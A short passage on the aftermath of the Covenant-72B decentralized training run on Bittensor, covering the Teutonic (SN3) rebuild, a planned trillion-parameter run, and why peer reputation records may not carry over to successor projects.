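Steeves rebuilt the project as Teutonic, with a new mechanism, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. He announced that it would train a trillion-parameter model, which BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls a bet that the network's incentives matter more than the people who built it. Some people connected to Templar moved to OpenAgents, according to that project's *OAPN #3*. The peers' records from Covenant-72B are therefore probably of little use to these successors, and a peer that behaved badly in that run could join one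 of them without its bad record.
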